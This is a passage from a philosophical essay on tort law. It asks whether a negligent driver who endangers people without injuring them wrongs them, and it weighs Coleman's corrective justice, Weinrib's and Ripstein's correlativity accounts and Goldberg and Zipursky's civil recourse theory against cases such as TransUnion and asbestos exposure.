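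Kavanaugh added that the 6,332 class members had not shown a large enough risk. This part of the opinion is hard to defend. Justice Thomas, dissenting, noted that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the class's reports in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

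Thomas's larger objection was historical. When the Constitution was written, a person who sued over a private right, such as a landowner suing for trespass, only had to allege that the right had been violated. She had to show damage only if she sued over a duty owed to the whole community. TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy to each consumer individually, so Thomas thought each of them could sue.

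A harm passes Kavanaugh's test if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue over. A harmless trespass presumably passes because courts have heard such claims for centuries, while Fortune's driving fails because they have not heard claims like it. But this only restates the contrast between the two cases without giving a reason for it.

The decision is about who may sue in federal court, and the majority did not deny that TransUnion had broken its duty to the 6,332. Kavanaugh wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, as Thomas noted in his dissent. On the majority's reasoning, a state could let people recover damages in its own courts for being put at risk, but Congress could not open the federal courts to the same claims by statute.

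### Assault and the danger nobody notices

Among the torts that need no loss, assault looks most like a near miss. If a man swings a bottle at your head and you duck, he has assaulted you, although nothing touched you. You only have to prove that you expected to be hit, not that you were hurt or even frightened.

Fortune did not intend to make anyone expect a collision, which is enough to rule out assault. Assault also requires that the victim expect contact. Suppose a man shoots at a woman asleep on a public beach, meaning to kill her, and misses. She sleeps through it and never finds out. He has committed attempted murder, but not assault, because she expected nothing, and not battery, because he did not touch her. She could have sued him for trespass if she had been asleep in her own garden, because he would have fired a bullet into it, or for battery if he had stroked her hair instead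 of shooting at her.

The woman on the beach has no claim in assault because assault protects people's peace of mind, not their safety, and hers was undisturbed even though she was in great danger. On the usual view, a man does commit assault if he points an unloaded gun at someone who believes it is loaded, even though there is no danger of that person being shot. Danger is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for assault.

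Kavanaugh also noted that the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* had offered no evidence that they knew about the alerts. If they won, many would first learn that they had been "injured" when a cheque arrived. He found it difficult to see how a risk they did not know about could entitle them to sue. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether distress at a known risk might be enough.

The remark about the cheque is a good argument only against claims for distress. The patient under anaesthetic might also first learn of the battery from her lawyer, and a landowner who was abroad might learn of a trespass from a neighbour. Neither had to notice anything at the time to have a claim, because the defendant interfered with her control over her body or land. There is therefore no general rule that people must know they are being wronged, and a person who never noticed a danger cannot sue for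 assault only because of the particular interest that assault protects.

Her claim would have to be more like the patient's, but it differs from that one too. The patient can refuse to be touched by a particular person for any reason or none. Nobody can have the same control over the risks other people impose on them, because every passing car imposes some, and a right to forbid them all would stop traffic. She could only have a right against unreasonable risks. To decide whether someone had violated it, a court would have to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it, which it never has to do when a stranger walks across someone's field.

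## Coleman: corrective justice as the repair of wrongful losses

Even if the people in the street have a right against unreasonable risks, and Fortune violated it, it isn't obvious what he should do about it. Fate left Mr. Hurt with medical bills and lost wages that somebody has to bear, but Fortune's driving caused no loss. The American legal philosopher Jules Coleman held that the core of tort law does corrective justice, which means putting right what one person has wrongfully done to another, and that it does this by repairing losses like Hurt's. In 1990 he changed his mind about who has the duty to repair them, and this affects how his theory treats Fortune.

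### Cancelling gains and losses

Coleman's early theory, the annulment thesis, holds that justice requires us to cancel wrongful gains and wrongful losses. Gardner (2012) explains in *Corrective Justice, Corrected* that the method does not matter. Each wrongdoer could pay his own victim, a court could match victims at random with wrongdoers whose gains were about the right size, or all the wrongdoers could pay their gains into a pool that compensates all the victims. One method may be cheaper than another, but any method that cancels the same gains and losses satisfies corrective justice equally well.

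Coleman therefore separated the ground of recovery, the reason a victim should get money, from what he called the mode of rectification, how she gets it. Hurt has a ground of recovery because he suffered a wrongful loss, but this does not mean that Fate must pay him.

The thesis is most plausible for theft. If someone steals a $300 bicycle, the thief has gained what the owner lost, and returning the bicycle cancels both. Carelessness is a harder case because the injurer's gain and the victim's loss usually differ. Claire Finkelstein, in *Tort Law as a Comparative Institution*, points out that if the injurer gained less than the victim lost, making the injurer pay for the whole loss takes more than she gained, while making her pay only her gain leaves the victim short. A common fund avoids the dilemma because the amount an injurer pays in need not equal the amount her victim receives.

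For this to work, a careless person has to gain something by being careless. Finkelstein borrows from economics the idea that the gain is the saved cost of taking care. Suppose a hundred delivery firms each skip a $500 brake service that reasonable care required. One van fails to stop and injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to $80,000. Each firm has a wrongful gain of $500, so the fund collects $50,000 and is $30,000 short. Finkelstein accepts that such a fund might need help from general taxes. On the economic view of negligence it usually would, because carelessness saves less than the expected cost of the injuries it causes.

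The ninety-nine firms that hurt nobody pay exactly as much as the one that did. In Finkelstein's version, at least, the annulment thesis thus removes outcome luck between wrongdoers, since what each of them owes depends on what he saved and not on who happened to be crossing the road. Fortune would owe whatever his glance at the shoe sale was worth to him, and Fate would owe the same. (Finkelstein thinks the thesis requires a fund of this kind, while Coleman's early writings suggest only that it allows one.)

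But none of this money goes to people who were merely in danger. They lost nothing, so they have no loss to cancel, however outrageous the conduct was. Most people would be furious with a man who raced past a school at 80 miles an hour for fun, even if he hit no one. Their fury may be a good reason to punish him, but it is not a loss, and the annulment thesis gives the children outside the school no claim against him or the fund.

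### Perry's objection

Coleman gave up the annulment thesis after presenting a draft defence of it in Oxford in July 1990. Gardner, who was there, recalls that the objections that changed Coleman's mind came mainly from Joseph Raz and Stephen Perry (not the Perry of *Negligence Without Harm*). *Tort Law and the Demands of Corrective Justice* (Coleman 1992), an article that grew out of a 1988 lecture, still defends annulment. It came out in the same year as *Risks and Wrongs*, the book in which he replaced that thesis.

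As Perry (1992) puts the objection in *The Mixed Conception of Corrective Justice*, the annulment thesis gives the person who caused a wrongful loss no special reason to repair it. The thesis is that the loss should be eliminated. That gives everyone a reason to help, called an agent-neutral reason. It does not give the injurer an agent-relative reason, one that applies to him because of what he did.

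Coleman came to agree. In his example, Josephine steals Ronald's radio, which gives her a reason to return it that the rest of us lack. Under the annulment thesis, the outcome would be equally just if a neighbour bought Ronald a new radio and someone else took away Josephine's gain.

The thesis also treats wrongful losses as one kind of loss that deserves compensation, alongside losses from handicaps and natural disasters, as Coleman himself admitted (Stone 1996). Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, concluded that it is really a theory of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share benefits and burdens.

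Gardner doubts that agent-relative reasons are the right way to describe what went wrong. If you promise to come to dinner, you can't keep the promise by sending someone else. But a court will accept damages paid by an insurer, a friend or an anonymous benefactor, so the reason to pay does not seem to be personal in the way a promise is. It doesn't help to say that the duty must belong to someone in particular, since every duty does.

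This is a fair criticism of Coleman's wording, but it does not save the annulment thesis in its original form. Gardner would repair the thesis instead of replacing it with Coleman's later theory. He would broaden it to cover some transactions that are not wrongs, and narrow it so that corrective justice undoes a transaction between two people by returning a loss to the person it came from. That person must then pay for the loss, or someone else must pay on his behalf, as a friend might pay a restaurant bill that is still yours.

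A drawback of Coleman's change of mind is that liability again depends entirely on outcome luck. The reason to pay now belongs to the person who caused the loss, so the ninety-nine firms that hurt nobody have no duty to repair it, and the hundredth owes the whole $80,000. Coleman also moved the recovery of wrongful gains out of corrective justice and into a separate category of restitution, so the $500 that each firm saved no longer counts.

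### The mixed conception

Coleman considered a "relational" view that deals only with wrongs and not with losses, as Perry's objection might suggest he should have done. On this view, someone who wrongs another person has a duty to put the wrong right. Coleman found it incomplete because it explains why Josephine in particular must act, but not why she must make good a loss. Simons (1992), in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, observes that the view might instead require a wrongdoer to apologize or accept punishment. It might even impose a duty on a negligent person who caused no harm.

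The theory in *Risks and Wrongs* combines the two views, so Coleman called it the mixed conception. He took from the relational view the idea that the duty falls on a particular person, and from the annulment thesis the idea that the duty is to repair losses. He later summed up the theory in *The Practice of Corrective Justice* as the principle that people who are responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair them.

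Coleman counts only setbacks to legitimate interests as harms. He defines a "wrong" as an action contrary to someone's right, whether or not the action was justified, and "wrongdoing" as unjustifiable conduct that results in harm. A loss is wrongful if it results from either. Corrective justice applies to the loss because it is wrongful, and the injurer must pay because of his part in causing it. In Coleman's words, such losses "are his, and, therefore, his to repair".

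Finkelstein reports that, in an ordinary case of carelessness, Coleman thought a defendant was responsible for a loss if the defendant was at fault, the faulty aspect of his conduct caused the loss, and the loss was within the risk that made the conduct faulty. Fate meets all three conditions. A manufacturer that prints an inadequate warning may fail the second if the injured customer never read the label, because a better warning would have changed nothing. Simons uses this example to show how Coleman's theory differs from an economic one, which might still hold the manufacturer liable to reduce risk or spread costs.

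Cases like that of Hal and Carla, who are both diabetic, led Coleman to hold that a justified action can still be a wrong. Hal is about to fall into a coma, and Carla is not there to ask, so he takes some of her insulin. Coleman thought Hal acted permissibly but still owes Carla compensation, because he infringed her property right.

Perry raises the case of two people whose actions together injure a third, when only one of them acted wrongly. If the victim's loss is simply "wrongful", the innocent person, who also helped to cause it, seems to owe repair as well. To avoid this, Perry reads Coleman as saying that a loss is wrongful only in relation to the particular conduct that made it so. He also argues that repair always depends on some fault in the injurer's conduct, or something like it, which he finds in Hal's deliberate taking of what was not his. Finkelstein replies that a justified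 act is not faulty in any way, and that on Perry's reasoning people who injure an attacker in self-defence would have to compensate him.

Perry and Finkelstein disagree about cases like Hal's, in which someone owes for a loss without having done anything blameworthy. Both assume that corrective justice starts with a loss and then determines who should bear it. Fortune did something blameworthy but caused no loss, so neither position helps the people Fortune endangered.

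The common fund has a different role in the mixed conception. Coleman still thought a state could replace tort with a scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates accident victims regardless of who was at fault. Under the annulment thesis, such a scheme would have been another way of doing corrective justice, but under the mixed conception it removes the victim's claim against the injurer, so corrective justice no longer requires anything. Simons found this distinction elusive.

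According to Gardner, Coleman kept the mixed conception in *The Practice of Principle* (2001). Coleman defended a pragmatist approach to legal theory in general in the book, and Perry, in his review *Method and Principle in Legal Theory* (2002), credited him with a sustained defence of the view that corrective justice is the best way to understand tort law. Corrective justice, on this view, is still a duty to repair wrongful losses, so the duty does not arise without a loss.

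### Whether Fortune did wrong

Fortune therefore owes nothing in corrective justice on the mixed conception. Coleman's definitions seem to go further and imply that Fortune did no wrong. As Simons points out, if "wrongdoing" is conduct that results in harm, negligent driving is not wrongdoing until it harms someone. If a "wrong" is an actual invasion of a right, merely threatening to invade one is not a wrong either.

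This would be the first of the four answers about Fortune, but Coleman did not argue for it. Simons notes that elsewhere in the same book Coleman distinguished negligent driving whose "wrongdoing" causes a loss from negligent driving whose wrongdoing does not, which makes sense only if wrongdoing can be harmless. Simons suggests widening both definitions to cover conduct that unjustifiably risks harming an interest or invading a right. Coleman could accept the change without altering his account of repair, since there would still be no loss to repair. So his theory fits the second answer, a wrong without redress, at least as well as the first.

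The result also depends on what counts as a harm. If exposure to serious danger itself sets back a person's interests, as the fourth answer holds, then Fortune caused a harm by unjustifiable conduct, and the mixed conception requires him to repair it. Coleman did not argue that risk is a harm, and according to Simons he hinted that the idea was problematic. But the mixed conception cannot rule the idea out, because it covers only what to do about wrongful losses once we have identified them.

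### Repair and other kinds of redress

Coleman objects that the relational view cannot explain why wrongdoers must make good the losses they cause. Even if he is right, this shows only that a theory of tort needs to mention losses, not that a wrong without a loss calls for no response. In one passage Finkelstein quotes, Coleman gave wrongdoers a duty "to repair their wrongs and the wrongful losses their wrongdoing occasions", as if these were two tasks, before describing the duty as one of repairing losses alone.

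Harmless trespass suggests that they are two tasks. A stranger who crosses your field wrongs you by Coleman's definition but causes no loss, so the mixed conception does not require him to repair anything. A court would still award you nominal damages and, if he kept doing it, perhaps an injunction. Coleman could say that these remedies serve some purpose other than corrective justice. He would then have to allow that courts may respond to a wrong that caused no loss, and they might be able to respond to Fortune's wrong too.

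Simons draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that the main duty of a person who acts with fault is to avoid the faulty conduct, not to compensate for its results. Breaking that duty could give rise to several different secondary duties, and he thinks that compensation for creating a risk, or an injunction against continuing to create it, may be consistent with corrective justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports his starting point. It describes the thought behind fault liability as being that I can demand that you take reasonable precautions not to harm me, though not that you never bump into me. Fortune failed to take the precautions that the people in the street could have demanded of him.

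An injunction is easier to defend than compensation because it stops a wrong, so the court doesn't need to measure a loss. It is useless against Fortune, whose danger was over in seconds, but it could help workers whose employer is still filling the workshop with asbestos dust. Compensation for risk is harder to justify. If the people Fortune endangered are no worse off, it is unclear what the money would compensate them for or how a court would decide the amount. Coleman's theory gives good reason to doubt that such a payment could count as repair, unless risk is itself a harm.

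Coleman did not rule out charging people for risk on other grounds. He called tort law a mixture of markets and morals, and as Perry notes, he accepted reducing and spreading risk as legitimate goals for it. He thought, for example, that strict liability for defective products made sense only in economic terms. Charging careless drivers for the danger they create would be consistent with this mixed conception if a legislature chose to do it. But the money could go to the treasury as easily as to the people put at risk, because the charge would not depend on any claim of theirs.

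Coleman shows that a duty to repair losses cannot apply to Fortune. To show that the people he endangered deserve no redress of any kind, one would have to argue that the wrong itself is incomplete until someone is hurt.

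## Correlativity: Weinrib and Ripstein on why the injury matters

Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein hold that the wrong in negligence is incomplete until someone suffers an injury. Coleman began with a loss and asked who should bear it, whereas Weinrib begins with the relationship between plaintiff and defendant, and Ripstein with the rights that people have against each other. On both Weinrib's and Ripstein's accounts, the people in the street have no tort claim against Fortune.

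### One injustice with two sides

In *Understanding Tort Law*, Weinrib (1989) identified two features that tort law could not lose without becoming something else. The claimant gets her money from the defendant, and the defendant must have caused her injury. If injurers paid the state, the law would be a system of fines, and if victims collected from a central fund, it would be a compensation scheme. Weinrib allowed that such a scheme might be desirable, but it would be an alternative to tort law. By contrast, lawyers could drop the requirement of fault and still recognize what remained as tort law.

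Weinrib explains why the two features belong together by what he calls correlativity, the idea that the defendant's wrong and the claimant's suffering of it are one injustice seen from two sides. Weinrib (2001) traces the argument back to Aristotle in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*.

1. Liability joins one person who did something to one person who suffered it. A court that orders Fate to pay Hurt makes a single judgment about the two of them. It does not decide to give Hurt some money and then, separately, to take the same sum from Fate.
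2. A reason for liability must therefore apply to both people. Whatever makes Fate's conduct an injustice must also make Hurt's injury an injustice.
3. Creating a risk does not single out a sufferer. It identifies at most a class of people who might be hurt.
4. So nobody is liable until the risk results in an injury to someone in that class.

The demand for two-sided reasons excludes most familiar policy arguments about tort. A defendant's wealth is a fact about him alone, so it can't justify making him pay this claimant. Weinrib (1989) made the same objection to deterrence in *The Special Morality of Tort Law*. The case for deterring careless drivers applies to a driver whether or not he hits anyone, so if deterrence were the point of tort law, claimants would not need to prove actual damage. The need for compensation is a fact about the claimant alone, since a woman with a broken leg needs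 the money just as much if she fell down her own stairs.

Kornhauser does not accept that the reasons must be two-sided because the lawsuit is. American antitrust and employment discrimination law also let one private party sue another, he points out, although legislatures passed those laws to serve public goals. An employee suing her employer is in the same two-party relationship as Hurt and Fate, but the law may let her sue in order to discourage discrimination.

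In *Justification in Private Law*, a review of Weinrib's main book, Simons (1996) argues that the demand also leads to the wrong results. In one example, Christine drives cautiously and obeys every rule but still causes an accident. American courts would not hold her liable, since she could have avoided the risk only by not driving at all. But on Simons's reading, Weinrib cannot count the burden of giving up driving in her favour, because it falls on her alone, so she would be negligent. Simons doubts that Weinrib would want this result.

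He proposes a looser version of the theory, in which private law still protects rights but several kinds of reasons can help determine what those rights are. Deterrence could then be one reason to recognize a right, perhaps even a right not to be carelessly endangered.

Courts have also occasionally relaxed the requirement of causation. Some women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed cancer but often could not prove which company had made the pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. New York's highest court went further in 1989, holding a manufacturer liable even if it appeared not to have supplied the claimant's mother, because liability depended on the overall risk the company had produced. Weinrib treated such cases as exceptions that attract attention only because lawyers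 think causation is fundamental. These cases also do little to help the people Fortune endangered, since the claimants were already ill.

### Why chance is not a defect

Weinrib agrees that Fortune's driving was as bad as Fate's. *Property, Wrongfulness and the Duty to Compensate* (Coleman 1987) quotes him as writing that the moral quality of an act is the same whether or not the harm it threatens occurs. He thought the requirement of causation would make no sense if tort law existed to judge that quality. On his view, the injury identifies Hurt as the person Fate must pay, and it fixes the amount.

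Anyone who complains that the two men drove alike but only one faces ruin is comparing two wrongdoers. For Weinrib, comparisons belong to distributive justice, which can involve any number of people, while corrective justice always involves exactly two. A driver who injures someone can't defend himself by proving that he drove carefully every other day. Fate likewise can't defend himself by pointing out that Fortune drove the same way, because what Fate owes Hurt depends on what he did to Hurt.

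This is a good answer to Fate. If you have put a man in a wheelchair, somebody else's better luck is a poor excuse. But the answer does not show that a society should want a system that depends so much on luck, and Weinrib did not claim that it does. He compared criticizing tort law for failing to deter or compensate to criticizing a turtle for failing to fly, and he said that his account gives no reason to prefer tort law to a general compensation scheme.

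The answer also leaves out the people in the street. Their complaint is that Fortune did something to them, and they can make it without comparing Fortune with Fate or themselves with Hurt.

### The objection from duty

A driver owes a duty of care to the people around him even before anyone is hurt. Adar and Perry think it is incoherent for the law to recognize this duty but attach no consequences to its breach.

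The philosopher Judith Thomson had argued that causing a harm distinguishes the injurer from everyone else, and Coleman replied that negligence distinguishes him just as well. If A unreasonably endangers B, that is true of A but not of everyone, and it is relevant to what B can claim from him. Weinrib thought that causation singles out the victim, but a danger can single out its victims too. For example, an employer who fills a workshop with asbestos dust can identify the people he is endangering from his payroll.

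Some of Weinrib's remarks support the objection. He wrote that the defendant's duty is "operative at the moment of action", and that the obligation to pay is only a consequence of it. He also thought that courts may prevent a wrongful harm as well as undo one. A court that orders a factory to make a dangerous boiler safe at the request of the family next door is enforcing a duty owed to that family while they are still unhurt. In describing how the duty works, Weinrib also referred to "the class of persons wrongfully put at risk", which suggests that its members have a complaint of some kind.

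Torts that require no loss create a further difficulty. A doctor who strokes a sleeping patient's hair does her an injustice, even though he leaves her no worse off. Weinrib accepts this, and uses nominal damages to show that violating a person's rights is different from reducing her welfare. He must therefore accept that a person can suffer an injustice just by having a right violated. If people had a right not to be carelessly endangered, Fortune would have violated it the moment he turned his head, and there would be a doer and a sufferer of the same injustice without any collision.

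Weinrib's best reply is that a duty can guide people before anyone's rights have been violated. A driver, for example, has to know in advance that he must watch the road. But he has that duty because pedestrians have a right to bodily integrity, and Fortune injured no one. The doctor did violate his patient's right to decide who touched her, because he touched her without her consent. His battery was therefore a completed violation even though it caused no loss, whereas Fortune's driving was the start of a violation that was never completed.

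The reply fits Weinrib's view of negligence as a single sequence from risk to injury. He thinks pressing the accelerator too hard and striking a pedestrian belong together because the same risk explains what was wrong with each. If they were separate events, each with its own legal significance, we would need a further reason for the law to require both. He relies on the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), in which oil spilled from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and burned a wharf. The defendants could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would catch fire, so they were not liable for the fire. They had been careless and the wharf's owners had suffered damage, but fire was not one of the risks that made spilling the oil careless.

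I find no step in this analysis that excludes a shorter sequence, one that ends when a person is exposed to the danger.

 

Whether exposure to risk can be an injustice without injury depends on what rights people have, and correlativity alone does not settle that. Weinrib derives rights to bodily integrity, property and the performance of contracts from what he calls personality, the capacity to act for purposes, whatever they may be. He does not include a right against being endangered, and Ripstein offers a reason for leaving it out.

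### A right to one's own means

A person can wish for anything, but she can set out to do only what she has the means to do. Ripstein (2011) identifies these means as a person's body, abilities and property in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, an article written against the civil recourse theorists. They are hers in the sense that she alone decides what to use them for. Her right to them does not depend on how useful they are or on whether her purposes are good. The idea comes from Kant, who thought of a wrong as an interference with another person's freedom.

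Ripstein's distinction between using and damaging what belongs to someone else follows from this right. Trespassers use a person's means without her permission, while negligent people damage those means through conduct that is too dangerous. In 2011 he called these wrongs trespass-based and harm-based, but Kornhauser reports that Ripstein calls them use-based and damage-based in his later book.

The law can forbid unauthorized use outright because people can pursue their own purposes without using what belongs to others, so an honest mistake about a boundary is no defence to trespass. But nobody can drive, build or even walk without some side effects on other people, and a law against all such effects would leave everyone unable to act. The law therefore forbids damage only when it results from conduct that was too dangerous, given that other people must be able to use their means too.

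The distinction explains why a harmless trespass is a tort but a harmless near miss is not. A stranger who crosses your field uses it for a purpose you did not choose, and that alone wrongs you, even if he does no damage. Fortune did not use anyone's body or property, so he could have wronged the people in the street only by damaging something of theirs. Ripstein holds that putting a person's means at risk still leaves her able to use them as she sees fit. The pedestrians could still decide for themselves where to go, and they went there.

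Ripstein concludes that people have no right that their means be secure, only a right that others not damage them by acting in ways that tend to cause damage. He is clearly right that there is no general right to security. A stranger who failed to warn you of a falling roof tile would violate such a right, and tort law does not usually require strangers to help. But someone could reject the general right and still believe in a narrower right that other people not endanger you unreasonably by what they do. The narrower right would not require anyone to warn you about the tile.

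Kornhauser raises the more general doubt that the rules of trespass help to determine what a landowner's right includes, so a theorist can't use the right to justify the rules without some independent account of the right. The same worry applies to danger, because if courts had always let people sue for near misses, a theorist might now describe freedom from unreasonable danger as part of having a body of one's own. Ripstein's best defence is his claim that danger, unlike use or damage, leaves a person in charge of her means, but this is not always true.

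Under Ripstein's theory, Fortune wronged nobody in the street, which is the first of the four answers. Weinrib's theory also fits that answer, although his phrase about people "wrongfully put at risk" sounds more like the second answer, that there was a wrong without redress.

### How the right survives in the remedy

Suppose someone goes home in your raincoat by mistake. He must give it back, and the simplest explanation is that it is still your coat. If he could end your right to it by violating it, the right would not constrain him much. Ripstein thinks your right also survives if the person carelessly ruins the coat. He can no longer return it, but your right still binds him, so he must give you the equivalent. He must also pay for any loss you suffer from being without a coat in the meantime, because its use belonged to you too.

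On this account, damages continue the right the claimant had all along. Coleman had to explain why a wrongful loss gives someone a new duty to repair it. Ripstein does not, because he thinks the duty to pay is what the original duty requires once the coat is gone. Gardner's example of the late lunch guest is similar, but Gardner thought the reasons for the duty survived the breach, whereas Ripstein thinks the right itself does.

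The pedestrians still have everything they had before Fortune looked away, so he has nothing to restore to them. This is a good reason to deny them substantial damages, but it does not show that he did them no wrong. The stranger who crossed your field has nothing to restore either, and Ripstein thinks he wronged you. If Fortune violated a right the pedestrians had, a court could award them a dollar for the same reason it awards you one. The argument against them therefore rests mainly on Ripstein's account of wrongs rather than his account of remedies.

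### A bullet, a poison and a danger outside the door

Weinrib's premise that a risk singles out no sufferer does not fit the case of the man who shoots at a woman asleep on a beach and misses, because he chose her as his target. If an injury mattered only because it identified the claimant, she could sue without one. To deny her claim, Weinrib has to say instead that her right to bodily integrity is intact, so his argument again depends on what rights people have.

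On Ripstein's theory, the man did not commit a private wrong against the woman, because the bullet did not touch her and she woke up with her body as much at her disposal as before. His intention makes no difference, since Ripstein holds that a bad motive does not turn an otherwise permissible act into a private wrong. But it is hard to believe that a man who tried to kill her wronged only the public. She could not sue under present tort law either, so the case is a weaker objection to Ripstein's theory as an account of the law than as an account of whom the man wronged.

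In the next case, a restaurant carelessly serves a customer a slow poison, and a doctor gives her the antidote before she feels anything. If the cook had poisoned her on purpose, he would have committed a battery whether or not it harmed her. Here she never fell ill, but without treatment her body would have stopped working within a week, so it was not in the condition it was in before the meal. Similarly, a mechanic who cuts halfway through a brake cable has damaged the car, even if the owner replaces the cable before it snaps. Ripstein could say that the restaurant damaged the customer's body and the doctor repaired it, and Weinrib could say that the risk had already become an injury. Her damages might come to no more than the cost of the treatment and a lost afternoon.

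This answer is harder to give if the poison harms only one in twenty of the people who swallow it, and nobody can tell which ones until they fall ill. The customer is in much the same position as Buckley, the pipefitter exposed to asbestos. In *Rothwell*, the House of Lords would not count even a visible change in the lungs as damage when it made no practical difference.

Ripstein compares being a wrongdoer to being an uncle, which a man either is or is not, so he cannot say that the customer has been wronged a little. He therefore has to draw a line between a damaged body and an endangered one, and the idea of means does not determine exactly where that line falls.

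The last case challenges his claim that danger leaves people in charge of their means. A rifle club sets up its range so carelessly that stray bullets could reach a row of houses. The residents stop using their gardens and go out as little as they can, but no bullet ever hits anyone or lands on their property. They have plainly lost something because of the club's carelessness, but for both theories the question is whether they had a right to it.

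Ripstein already has an answer for the gardens. He groups negligence with nuisance, the tort of unreasonably interfering with a neighbour's use and enjoyment of her land. Noise or smoke can be a nuisance even if it damages nothing, as long as it is more than neighbours should have to put up with. An owner who can't safely sit in her garden has a similar complaint. So Ripstein's theory includes a wrong that consists of restricting what someone can do with her property, without touching or physically damaging it.

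A lodger who owns no land and no longer walks to work is in a weaker legal position. She can't sue in nuisance, which protects people with rights in land, and she can't sue for false imprisonment because nobody has confined her. Ripstein might compare her to the shopkeepers on the island, who depended on a bridge that wasn't theirs, as she depended on a street that isn't hers.

But the comparison fails because the shopkeepers lost the use of something that belonged to someone else, while the lodger is giving up some of the use of her own body to avoid being injured by the club. Even on Ripstein's account, that injury would violate her rights. He also describes harm-based torts as concerned with how one person's activities affect the ability of others "to continue using their own means", and the club has reduced that ability without shooting anyone.

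Restricted use should therefore count as interference, at least when the danger is unreasonable and a sensible person would stay indoors because of it. Ordinary careful traffic also keeps people off the road, but this would not count, because the traffic is not unreasonably dangerous. Ripstein already accepts that tort law does not protect unusually sensitive people from ordinary life.

Such a claim would cover much less than a claim for risk. Fortune's pedestrians changed no plans, so they would still have nothing to sue for. A resident who walked past the rifle club every morning without ever having heard of it would be in more danger than the lodger but would have no claim, because she went on using her body as she pleased. The lodger's damages would depend on what she had given up, not on how likely she was to be shot, much as an award for medical monitoring depends on the price of the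 test.

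## Civil recourse: a power to act against the wrongdoer

The American law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky think a court that awards damages is giving the claimant a way to act against the person who wronged her, which they call civil recourse. Weinrib and Ripstein think the court is enforcing a right she had all along. People can respond to a wrong that did them no harm, so civil recourse looks more promising for the people Fortune endangered than a theory based on repair. Yet Goldberg and Zipursky have defended the harm requirement at length.

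### Who starts the lawsuit

In *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*, Zipursky (2003) pointed out that Hurt has to sue Fate himself, because the state does not do it for him. If Hurt would rather forgive Fate, or can't face the trouble of suing, Fate keeps his money. If Hurt does sue, and proves that Fate wronged him in a way that tort law specifies, the state lets him use its courts to make Fate pay. Zipursky explains this by the principle that anyone who has been wronged is entitled to some avenue of recourse against the wrongdoer.

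One version of the argument is that, because the state stops people from taking revenge, it must give them a power to act against the wrongdoer. Ripstein quotes an early statement by Zipursky that the state "takes away the liberty of private retribution" and offers a right to sue in its place.

The fullest statement of the theory is Goldberg and Zipursky's book *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). According to Geistfeld's *Tort Law and Civil Recourse*, the book's thesis is that tort law exists primarily to put the principle of civil recourse into practice. Each tort is a legal wrong to a particular person, who can then sue whoever committed it.

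Zipursky thinks this is incompatible with corrective justice. If Fate had a legal duty to repair Hurt's losses, he would be breaking the law every day he failed to send a cheque, and the state could enforce the duty without waiting for Hurt. Under some criminal fraud statutes, the state does make fraudsters repay people who never asked for their money back. In tort, Zipursky argues, Fate has only a liability, which means that Hurt has a power over him and can choose whether to use it.

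Ripstein replied in 2011 that the holder of any private right decides whether to enforce it. A customer who has not paid for a service owes the money, although no court will collect it until the creditor sues. A landowner can ask for an injunction against a neighbour's unlawful noise, but if she puts up with it instead, nobody infers that the neighbour was free to make it. On Ripstein's theory, Hurt's right survives the collision, so Hurt still decides whether to enforce it.

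This is a good answer, and the remaining disagreement is small. Ripstein himself accepts that there is no duty of repair until the claimant demands it and a court upholds the demand.

### The variety of remedies and wrongs

Zipursky also objected that many remedies, such as punitive damages, have nothing to do with making the victim whole. Goldberg and Zipursky add the example of a victim with an "eggshell" skull, who suffers terrible injuries from a slight knock and can recover for all of them. They doubt that justice requires a barely culpable defendant to pay so much, and think the rule makes more sense if tort law is about redress.

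Ripstein's answer on the eggshell victim is convincing. The victim gets back what the defendant took from her, which was hers however fragile it was. He has more trouble with punitive damages. When a court reasons about punishment or social benefit, he is inclined to treat its reasoning as a defective attempt to settle a dispute between two people. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test against the law if a theorist can dismiss as a mistake any award that doesn't fit it.

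The two sides also disagree about why tort law protects the interests it does. Goldberg and Zipursky think courts built up the list of protected interests over time from ordinary social norms, choosing those important enough to justify restricting other people's freedom. Freedom from annoyance did not qualify. Ripstein objects that importance can't explain the list. A drowning man's interest in being rescued could hardly be more important, but a stranger who watches him drown usually commits no tort, while a stranger who harmlessly crosses his field does. He thinks tort law protects what already belongs to people, and social norms only help courts apply that idea to particular activities.

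Zipursky's remaining objection concerns people who can't sue even though a tort foreseeably injures them. Suppose a company lies to a bank about its finances, and the bank's losses ruin a supplier who never heard the lie. The supplier can't sue the company for fraud, because only someone who relied on a false statement made to her can sue for fraud. This is awkward for Coleman, who thought people responsible for wrongful losses must repair them, but not for Ripstein, who can say that the company violated no right of the supplier's.

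Ripstein concludes that civil recourse is how courts put corrective justice into effect, and is therefore not an alternative to it. But he warns Goldberg and Zipursky against basing civil recourse on the desire for revenge, an idea he finds them committed to in varying degrees. People also resent conduct that is not a tort, such as a malicious act that violates no right or a stranger's letting someone drown.

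Near misses make the problem worse. A pedestrian who leaps out of Fortune's way may be angrier than one whose coat he splashes and ruins, and the state forbids her to retaliate just as it forbids Hurt. If courts exist to give angry people a substitute for revenge, she seems to deserve one too. Goldberg and Zipursky could appeal to John Locke, since their bargain resembles his account of life without government. Locke thought anyone could punish a wrongdoer, but only a person who had suffered damage could demand reparation. This rule would exclude the pedestrian, but it assumes the harm requirement without explaining it.

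### Unrealized torts

In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) considered claims by people at heightened risk of an illness that has not appeared, such as workers exposed to asbestos. They rejected the two most direct ways of bringing such a claim and narrowed a third, but found a different basis for awarding the cost of medical tests.

Goldberg and Zipursky say that there are no inchoate torts, so on their view the exposure can't be treated as a tort counterpart of the crime of attempt. They require the claimant to prove a "realized wrong", and they contrast their approach with that of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes and most leading tort scholars.

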